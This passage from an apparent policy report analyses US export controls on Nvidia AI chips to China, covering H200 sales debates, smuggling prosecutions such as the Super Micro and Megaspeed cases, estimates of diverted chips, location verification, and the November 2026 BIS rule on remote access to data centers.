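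The argument about dependence is more serious. Developers write AI software for a particular family of chips, and moving it to another takes time and money. If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will adapt their software to Huawei's, and Huawei could eventually sell the chips and software together abroad. Huang said in December 2026 that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Kessler made a related argument for the January rule, that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

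Critics can answer that Beijing decides how dependent Chinese companies become. In 2026 the United States approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips, but China, seeking to reduce its reliance on American technology, let in only a few tens of thousands. Huang's side could reply that three years of restrictions had already convinced Beijing it could not count on American suppliers. If so, selling H200s now would do little to reverse the damage.

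Opponents of the sales argue that Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than anything else. Mast told a hearing in January 2026 that if Nvidia sold its chips freely, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200 chips to China*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also opposes selling China powerful chips. Even the small deliveries of 2026 were significant for the companies that got them. A company with 10,000 H200s has about five times the processing power that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

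Supporters reply that the H200 is an old chip by American standards, and that the quota leaves the United States with at least twice as many H200s as China. But Chinese companies can make up for older chips by buying more, as BIS argued when it added the density test in 2023. The quota also limits China relative to the United States only in chips of the same model, so it does not cap China's total computing power.

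Much of the disagreement depends on whether an imported H200 replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the supply. If it replaces one, Huawei loses a sale and China gains little computing power. If Chinese factories are already making all the AI chips they can, the import adds to the supply. The second case was closer to the truth in 2025. Kessler's estimate of at most 200,000 Huawei AI chips that year was less than a quarter of the number BIS later approved for export in six months. Beijing's import limits suggest it worries that H200s will replace Chinese chips in the longer run, since a company with plenty of H200s has less reason to wait for Huawei. Both can be true, in which case sales help China's AI developers now and hurt its chipmakers later. The United States would then be giving up a fairly certain security advantage for a commercial one that Beijing can block at any time.

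## Smuggling, inspections and prosecutions, 2022 to 2026

In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since the United States began allowing their sale there. By then smugglers had probably brought in several times as many restricted chips.

The rules already covered those chips, but a seller usually deals only with the next buyer. Server makers put Nvidia's chips into machines that may then pass through distributors and data center companies. Jensen Huang testified in December 2026 that leaks probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026).

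In a typical diversion, a company in a third country orders servers in its own name, claims it will use them there, and sends them on to China. Brokers then resell them, sometimes for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the American research group Epoch AI. Reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, so US officials have to catch them before they arrive.

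Chip smuggling seems to have grown after BIS tightened the chip rules in October 2023. Gregory Allen, a policy researcher, told a House committee that he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before then. Industry sources told him that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024.

### Four cases

The largest case involves servers from the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of these allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Exporters then expected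 the AI Diffusion framework to require licenses for most of Southeast Asia from May 15, which may explain the timing.

Super Micro noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that the men deceived the company's compliance staff.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, to the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he conspired with Liaw and Chang to divert servers, partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. Prosecutors said one of Shao's own companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). He faces three conspiracy charges,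 each matching one in the March case, that together carry up to 30 years in prison.

The table sets this case beside three that ended in guilty pleas or settlements.

| Case | Goods | Charges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw, Chang and Shao | About $2.5 billion of servers ordered, at least $510 million allegedly diverted within weeks | Conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | Liaw awaits trial; Chang and Shao are fugitives |
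| Hao Global, a Texas company | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | Smuggling and unlawful exports | The company and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Applied Materials | About $126 million of chipmaking equipment, sent to SMIC through South Korea | BIS civil charges | Settled in February 2026 for $252 million |
| Cadence Design Systems | Chip design software, for China's National University of Defense Technology | Criminal conspiracy and BIS civil charges | Pleaded guilty in 2025; the BIS penalty was $95 million |

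Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). American prosecutors can do little to people who, like the two fugitives, stay in China or Taiwan, so help from other governments matters. Prosecutors in Singapore have charged the head of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner in the region, with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers. He has pleaded not guilty. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth about $13 million that had been declared as computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

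Sellers do stop some orders. Within two weeks of the first Super Micro case, the Justice Department charged two Americans and a Hong Kong resident with trying to send servers to China through a Thai company. Nvidia told CRN that the men had failed its checks and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. From 2023 to November 2025 it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. It rented many of them to Chinese companies for remote use, which was generally legal if Megaspeed had no Chinese parent company.

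The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026), and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Later that year Nvidia checked the company's data centers at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation.

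The missing 50,000 chips are the best-known evidence against Megaspeed, but Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and found "substantially" all of the chips. Huang went further and said that Nvidia had "counted every one", but Nvidia has not published the count. According to Grunewald, two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips and has announced an inventory audit.

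The December indictment is stronger evidence than the first count, because prosecutors had to persuade a grand jury of probable cause. They allege that Shao paid for servers on Megaspeed's behalf, sent them to China and used his own companies to hide who had ordered them. No court has tested these allegations. The indictment charges three men but not Megaspeed, and it does not accuse Nvidia or Huang. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026).

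Megaspeed's ownership is a separate legal question, because if its ultimate parent were Chinese, the headquarters test of 2023 would have required a license for every advanced chip it bought. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

### How many chips reached China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from shipping records, court cases and Chinese dealers' offers, each of which gives an incomplete or inaccurate count.

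The newest estimate, from December 4, 2026, is also the highest. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they use, have ended up in China. The firm compares chip shipments with the data centers it can find outside China. It also cites trade records in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia creates such a gap.

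The gap also includes ordinary servers that need no license. But the analysts note that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 in value, far too high for ordinary machines. That is good evidence that many contain AI chips. The analysts put the value visible in public trade data at about $11 billion for 2026 alone. However, their 1.5-gigawatt total relies partly on private data, and they give no range for it.

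Converting gigawatts into chips adds more uncertainty. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.2 million H100s. The newer B200 needs about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so the same power could run roughly 840,000 B200s, with the computing power of 1.9 million H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* gives a higher count, which would leave only one kilowatt for each chip.

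| Estimate | Period | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, December 2026 | Up to 2026 | Chip shipments compared with known data centers, plus trade records | More than 1.5 gigawatts, no range | Relies partly on private data |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records | $3.2 billion of servers | Covers one route and includes servers without AI chips |
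| C4ADS, September 2026 | 2023 to January 2026 | Count of chips named in procurement and trade documents | About $15 million | Misses anything the documents do not name |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | Simulation from court cases and press reports | 660,000 H100 equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Has to guess how much smuggling goes undetected |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | Simulation from press reports and dealers' listings | About 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Dealers may exaggerate or list the same stock twice |

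China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Some of those servers could have held H20 chips, which could be exported to China without a license until April 2025.

Epoch AI's April study explains its method most fully. The researchers listed every alleged diversion they could find, discounted the weaker allegations, and then allowed for undetected cases. In their middle scenario, they assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, so they counted four smuggled chips for each one in the known cases. They based that assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. They also made a second estimate from the number of Chinese dealers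 and the size of their sales, and averaged the two.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in the listed cases. If Nvidia did later find all of Megaspeed's chips, the list's total falls by about two-fifths, although the model allows for that possibility. The list also treats the two cases as separate, but prosecutors have since connected them, so some servers could be counted twice.

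CNAS, a Washington research institute, made the earliest of these estimates. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS called the data patchy. The wide range in the table comes from *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025).

The estimates are closer than they look. If the $11 billion of trade in 2026 all went on eight-chip B200 servers at $400,000 each, it would buy 220,000 chips, equal to about 500,000 H100s. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 for the years through 2025 gives about 1.2 million, near the bottom of what 1.5 gigawatts implies. The agreement between CNAS and Epoch AI is weaker evidence, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its model from CNAS. Even so, a total in the hundreds of thousands seems much more likely than one in the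 tens of thousands. Two independent kinds of evidence support the higher total, and prosecutors have alleged a single scheme involving, by Epoch AI's count, roughly 80,000 chips.

### What inspectors can see

BIS tries to catch diversion partly through end-use checks, which are visits to a foreign buyer before or after a shipment. An officer can verify whether the company has real premises, whether the goods are there and whether their serial numbers match the seller's records. BIS made about 1,500 checks in fiscal 2023, covering all kinds of controlled goods.

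Inspectors see only what is in the building on the day they visit. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas, first for the company's auditors and later for a Commerce Department inspection. BIS had reason to expect something like this, because a December 2024 press investigation, which Allen cited in his testimony, had found smugglers copying serial numbers onto other servers before inspections.

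Turning on a random sample of machines and reading the identity stored in each chip would expose most replicas. Inspectors, or anyone approving an order, can also check whether the buyer has enough electricity, which doesn't require a site visit. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case was reportedly OBON, of Bangkok. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, according to Grunewald, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

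If BIS cannot confirm that a buyer is genuine, it can put the company on the Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer use license exceptions for that buyer, and they need a signed statement from it about how it will use the goods, even if the goods are uncontrolled. In October 2022 BIS added deadlines aimed mainly at China and Russia. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days BIS can move the company to the Entity List. China became more cooperative within weeks. The threat of being listed works best on companies that depend on American suppliers.

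Reuters reported in August 2025 that officials had also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers. The devices can reveal a whole route, but investigators have to choose the right shipment in advance.

### Staff, penalties and informants

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the BIS enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026, with 25 officials stationed overseas (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The unit's budget is about 5 percent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. BIS as a whole had $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026).

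The administration asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget to $301 million for fiscal 2027, with 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. Kessler said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the request would less than triple it. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg said 290 of the new positions would go to enforcement agents in the United States. BIS has already expanded abroad. Axios (2025) reported 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, though that count may have covered fewer kinds of job than the 65 in the request.

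BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but GAO found that the agency had no long-term plan for the staff it needed, so more money might be spent on the wrong things.

BIS's penalties have grown faster than its staff. It imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and Kessler said in July 2026 that administrative penalties for the year were already twice those of 2025. BIS can usually win a civil case without showing that the exporter meant to break the law, while criminal prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the violation was willful. BIS can also bar a violator from receiving American exports.

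A few large companies account for much of the increase in fines. The settlement with Applied Materials alone was almost 16 times the total for 2024. Companies that pay such fines, like Seagate, have assets and customers to protect, so fines give them a strong reason to check their buyers. But a trading company with two employees and no American property can close instead of paying.

BIS therefore relies on legitimate sellers to spot bad customers. It published the May 2025 guidance and also writes to companies privately about particular buyers.

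Insiders often know more about a diversion than the seller or BIS does. The Treasury Department can pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in large sanctions and money-laundering cases, and a related export case can sometimes count toward the reward. A 2025 bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give BIS its own reward program. This could be a cheap way to find cases that inspectors miss, since a large diversion needs warehouse staff, shippers and bookkeepers, any of whom might report it for a share of the fine.

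### Finding a chip by the delay of its reply

Location verification would let a seller or BIS check on a chip after it has left the warehouse. The simplest version uses the reply-time measurement that BIS suggested in the AI Diffusion framework:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip, which uses it to sign messages without revealing it.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
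3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, to make sure that the right chip answered, and records the time the exchange took.

Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a limit on distance:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a company says its H100s are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from one of them after 3 milliseconds. Signals travel through optical fiber at 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 3 ÷ 2 = 300 kilometers away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is 450 kilometers. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in Hainan. A second server in Kuala Lumpur would narrow the area further.

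If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometers away by fiber, a range that includes Hainan. But a chip in Johor on a slow network could take just as long to reply. Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer, so a fast reply can rule out a distant location, while a slow reply alone doesn't establish where the chip is.

The method is also too coarse to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on. A 300-kilometer circle around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, and Hong Kong is next to the Chinese city of Shenzhen. The method also cannot show who is using a chip or for what. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, another machine near the server could answer in the chip's place.

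A smuggled chip might also never respond, because its new owner can keep it off the internet. The system would still reveal that the chip was missing much sooner than a yearly visit would. Replica servers could not respond either. To use this information, the government would have to decide how many unresponsive chips a customer may have before losing access to new ones, and allow for broken chips and secure data centers with no outside connection.

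Products that check a chip's location already exist. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location partly from how quickly the chip replies to Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose to install it, at first on Blackwell chips, which include the B200. Lucid Computing, an American startup, also offers location checks for Nvidia chips. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was expanding its tracking of chips in Southeast Asia.

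### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia opposes a requirement to build such controls into its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that hidden access or a remote off switch would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. Advocates of location checks reply that the checks require neither, because the chip only has to sign a number. Nvidia's recent data center chips already sign messages with built-in keys to prove to customers that the chips are genuine. Reber's argument is strong against an off switch, which some lawmakers have suggested, but much weaker against a location check that only measures how long the chip takes to reply.

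The commercial objection is harder to answer. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip in July 2025, it cited American proposals for location tracking. Buyers elsewhere may also dislike a chip that reports to an American company. Advocates can argue that those buyers have few good alternatives for now, and that a fast signed reply from the chip might spare them a license application or an inspection.

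Nvidia has also argued that the problem was small. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. By December 2026 he had told senators that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Nvidia's checks have stopped some buyers, but Aperia and Megaspeed both became official partners of the company.

Voluntary location-checking software does not stop smuggling, because smugglers will not install it. The Chip Security Act would make location checks mandatory. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the act was in the House's final defense bill.

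## Remote access to chips abroad, from the 2009 opinion to the November 2026 rule

A chip that stays in a Malaysian data center will pass any location check, even if all its users are in China. A developer in Hangzhou can upload training data to the data center, train a model there and download it. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, provided the company that bought the chips had no parent company in China.

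### Why renting was not exporting

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that the EAR did not cover a company providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud service, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The provider keeps the machine, and the customer gets only the results of its own calculations. No commodity, software or technology passes between them, so there is no export to license.

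BIS treated software the same way. A foreign customer's use of a program on an American server was not an export, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

The opinion mattered little at first. Amazon had begun renting out computing power only in 2006, and a civilian customer in China could buy most ordinary processors anyway. The opinion became important in October 2022, when BIS began refusing to license chips that the same customer could still rent. Withdrawing it would not have restricted these rentals, because the definition of an export would have stayed the same.

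There was also an argument for leaving the gap open, which was that a provider can cut off a Chinese customer at any time, while nobody in the United States can shut off a chip in Shenzhen. The argument is fairly good for running AI models, because the customer has to keep renting the chips. It is much weaker for training, because the customer keeps the trained model after losing access.

### Partial measures, 2024 to 2026

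BIS asked for public comments on remote access in October 2023. In January 2024 it proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The proposal relied on the emergency powers that presidents use for sanctions, so BIS did not have to show that anyone had exported an item.

Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify each foreign customer's identity and certify their procedures to the Commerce Department every year. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then have restricted or blocked particular accounts.

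The proposal would mainly have given the government information. A Chinese company that used its real name could have kept training unless officials stepped in, and the proposal did not cover a Malaysian company renting out its own chips. BIS does not appear to have finalized it. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the reports on AI training, but not the older order that called for the identity checks.

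The AI Diffusion framework of January 2025 also restricted renting by buyers in partner countries, as JD Supra noted, but BIS stopped enforcing it before companies had to comply.

When BIS announced that decision in May 2025, it also issued a policy statement on AI training for Chinese customers. The agency warned that existing end-use controls could require a license in three situations: when a company sold chips to a foreign cloud provider, when the provider changed how it used chips it already had, and when an American person or company supported the training. The controls applied only if the person or company involved knew that the training was for a company based in China or another D:5 country and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

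The second condition made the guidance narrow. A provider renting chips to Alibaba for a shopping assistant had no reason to think the guidance applied, and a customer with military plans was unlikely to disclose them. But BIS had established that a new use for a chip already abroad could require a license, and 18 months later it used the same idea without the military condition.

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) required a data center in Shanghai with licensed H200s to disclose its Chinese remote users, but did not require this of one in Malaysia.

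### The end-use control of November 2026

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, added § 744.24 to the EAR. BIS required a license for the chips and servers that make renting possible, but did not declare renting itself to be an export.

Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced computing items now needs a license if they know the items will be used in a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement applies worldwide, including in Japan and Germany, where the same sale would otherwise need no license. It covers the items in 3A090 and 4A090, except high-bandwidth memory, along with related software and technology.

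A dealer's liability depends on what it knew at the time of the sale. The data center's operator usually knows much more than the dealer about who will use the chips, so a careful dealer has to ask the operator. BIS wrote in the rule that data centers, foundries and exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect ownership (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

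BIS introduced the headquarters test in 2023 for companies that buy chips, and it now also applies to companies that rent them. The Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as Chinese, while a Singapore company with a few Chinese investors but no Chinese parent does not, although the investors are a reason to look more closely.

Morrison Foerster also mentions an exception for commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that choose which videos, products or advertisements to show people. The exception would be most useful to Chinese companies with large audiences abroad, such as ByteDance. It would be hard to police, because the chips that train a recommender can also train a language model.

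### Counting to 12,000,000

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The limit allows up to 757 H100s, or 333 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000 each. Nvidia also sells chips of the B200's generation in racks of 72, so an operator could rent out four racks to Chinese companies without exceeding the limit, but not five. An installation of this size is small by current standards, since 757 H100s need only about one megawatt of power.

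Suppose a Japanese company runs a data center in Osaka with 5,000 H100s and wants to buy more. Whether the seller needs a license depends on how much computing power the data center will provide to Chinese companies.

| Rented to Chinese companies | Total TPP | License needed under the end-use control? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s to one company | 9,499,200 | No |
| 600 H100s to one company and 200 to another | 12,665,600 | Yes |
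| 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in a linked data center in Tokyo | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in a separate data center in Tokyo | 6,332,800 at each | No |
| 400 B200s to one company | 14,400,000 | Yes |

In the second case, the seller seems to need a license even for chips that only Japanese customers will use, because the test is what the data center as a whole provides. Morrison Foerster therefore suggested that operators with several sites consider serving Chinese customers from separate facilities.

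The second case also assumes that BIS adds together the computing power rented by all Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster described the limit as covering computing power for "companies" based in the restricted countries, while Wiley described it as covering power provided to "an entity". If the limit applied to each customer separately, two unrelated Chinese companies could together rent twice as much as one could alone. Morrison Foerster listed the method of adding up computing power among the main subjects for public comment.

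Data centers count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Cloud companies commonly run their sites this way so that one can take over when another fails. A large provider with a few hundred H100s for Chinese customers in each of several cities could therefore exceed the limit even if no single site does.

The limit also applies to computing speed rather than the total amount of computing a customer receives. A company that rents 757 H100s all year gets about 6.6 million chip-hours and stays below the limit, while one that rents 5,000 for a single day gets 120,000 chip-hours and appears to exceed it.

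### Chips that are already abroad

An ordinary export control applies when goods move. But an operator in Osaka could buy chips for Japanese customers and take on a large Chinese tenant two years later without moving the chips.

BIS dealt with this through in-country transfers, which the EAR defines as changes in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. If the new tenant takes the data center over the limit, the change in end use requires a license. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in the original export, for example because it bought the servers secondhand.

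This also reduces a weakness of earlier rules that depended on what the seller knew. An operator that lies to the dealer about its customers has probably broken a rule, even if the dealer has not. Punishing a foreign operator is difficult, so the main threat is that it will lose access to new American chips.

BIS also removed the de minimis allowance, so controlled American chips inside a foreign-made system remain subject to US rules however small their share of its value. A reseller who knows about the forbidden use needs a license.

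Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so the control also depends on the foreign direct product rule. Before the AI Diffusion framework, that rule covered an advanced chip only if it was going to a restricted country or a company based in one. The framework extended the rule to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept this extension in November 2026. Without it, a Taiwanese-made server sold to a Japanese data center might have remained outside US jurisdiction, no matter who rented it.

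### The effective date and the 90 days

Reports differed on when companies had to comply. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 16, said that the rule took effect immediately. Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licenses.

The rule took effect three days after BIS released it. The 90-day period applies only to data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese and other covered companies before publication. They can continue while they seek a license, but must have one within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". A seller shipping new chips to such a data center on November 20 could not use the 90-day period, although a separate, conditional provision applied to shipments already on their way.

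| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2026 | BIS releases the rule |
| November 19, 2026 | The license requirements take effect |
| December 19, 2026 | The 30-day provision for qualifying shipments already on their way ends |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments are due |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers already serving covered companies above the limit must have a license |

### Data centers that served Chinese companies before the rule

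BIS made several statements in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers with Chinese users. Morrison Foerster called these statements significant and contestable. The statements could expose operators to fines for past rentals.

Operators can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014. Wiley agreed with them that the older law did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would require a license. In 2023, BIS also asked the public how it should deal with such services, which suggests that it did not consider them already illegal.

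The government has better arguments about particular cases. If the buyer was secretly a Chinese company's subsidiary, the purchase needed a license under the 2023 headquarters test. If the operator knew that its customer was training a model for military intelligence, the controls BIS described in May 2025 applied. A third possible argument, that a Chinese company renting a whole data center was the chips' real end user, is weaker because the EAR define an end user as someone who both receives and uses an item, and a tenant never receives the chips.

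Operators seem to have the stronger case on ordinary commercial renting. They still have to decide before February 17 whether to apply for a license, which would mean telling BIS how much computing power they have been providing to Chinese companies. BIS could use that information in a case about past rentals.

### Five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires sellers to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who rents the chips. For example, a supplier needs a license to sell H100s to a Malaysian bank for the bank's own use. BIS said the five countries had a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

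The license requirement does not apply if the recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements. Singapore's government noted this exemption in a statement reported in Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Google can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor would need one.

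There is a security reason for the difference. An American company has property and executives within reach of US courts and more to lose than a newly formed trading firm. But the exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, much as the AI Diffusion framework did. The exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American company renting chips to Chinese customers still has to consider the worldwide end-use control.

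### Foundries and the old framework

BIS also narrowed the ways foundries and packaging companies can overcome the January 2025 presumption that an unfamiliar customer's chip is a controlled AI processor. The change affects chips from designers that are neither "approved" nor "authorized", depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. It partly addresses the senators' June complaint about custom chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

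BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion framework from the regulations 18 months after it stopped enforcing it. It deleted several license exceptions and 4E091, the code for AI model weights. It also restored the license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that the framework had rewritten. It kept the wider foreign direct product rule and an exception for chip manufacturing.

The removal of 4E091 makes the control over computing power more important, because a Chinese company that trains a model abroad can take the weights home without a US license for them.

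### Who wrote the rule

In its press release, BIS credited the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which was unusual. It also used the term "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general.

Relations between the Treasury and Commerce Departments were poor at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the previous week that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension on the day BIS released the rule and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News.

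But BIS had at least some part in preparing the rule. On November 12, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process as saying the department was completing the rule. Political pressure over Megaspeed may explain the timing, but BIS had been considering remote access for three years.

### Responses from industry and abroad

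Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits under the rule (Morales 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Nvidia might sell fewer chips to a customer that lost those clients, but its next sale to a customer that ignored the rule could be illegal.

Malaysia had the most to lose among the five countries. It had attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said operators should follow the American rules and his government would inform all 117 approved projects. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that data center tenants had illegally reexported chips. A week before the rule took effect, he had said Malaysia was considering its own law to monitor data centers' use of advanced chips,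 according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating, telling parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept American conditions for American companies but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported him as saying that, under one condition, chips American companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States. The November rule instead controls advanced chips going to Malaysia and their use there, so Anwar may have been describing a separate demand in trade talks.

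Forecasts of the economic damage vary. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reported that projects relying on demand from Chinese AI companies could be at risk. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, chair of the country's investment agency, expected no short-term effect on existing companies, according to Malaysiakini's *US licensing rules for Nvidia chips unlikely to affect Malaysia* (2026). He may be right about the next few months, because companies keep the chips they already have. But the rule will affect half-built data centers that still need chips much sooner than full ones, and the government had not finished studying the longer-term effect.

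Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised Singapore's cooperation and said the country could help set a standard for trusted AI data centers (AsiaOne, *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres*, 2026). A later agreement could still exchange security checks for easier access, like the one BIS offered data centers in 2024.

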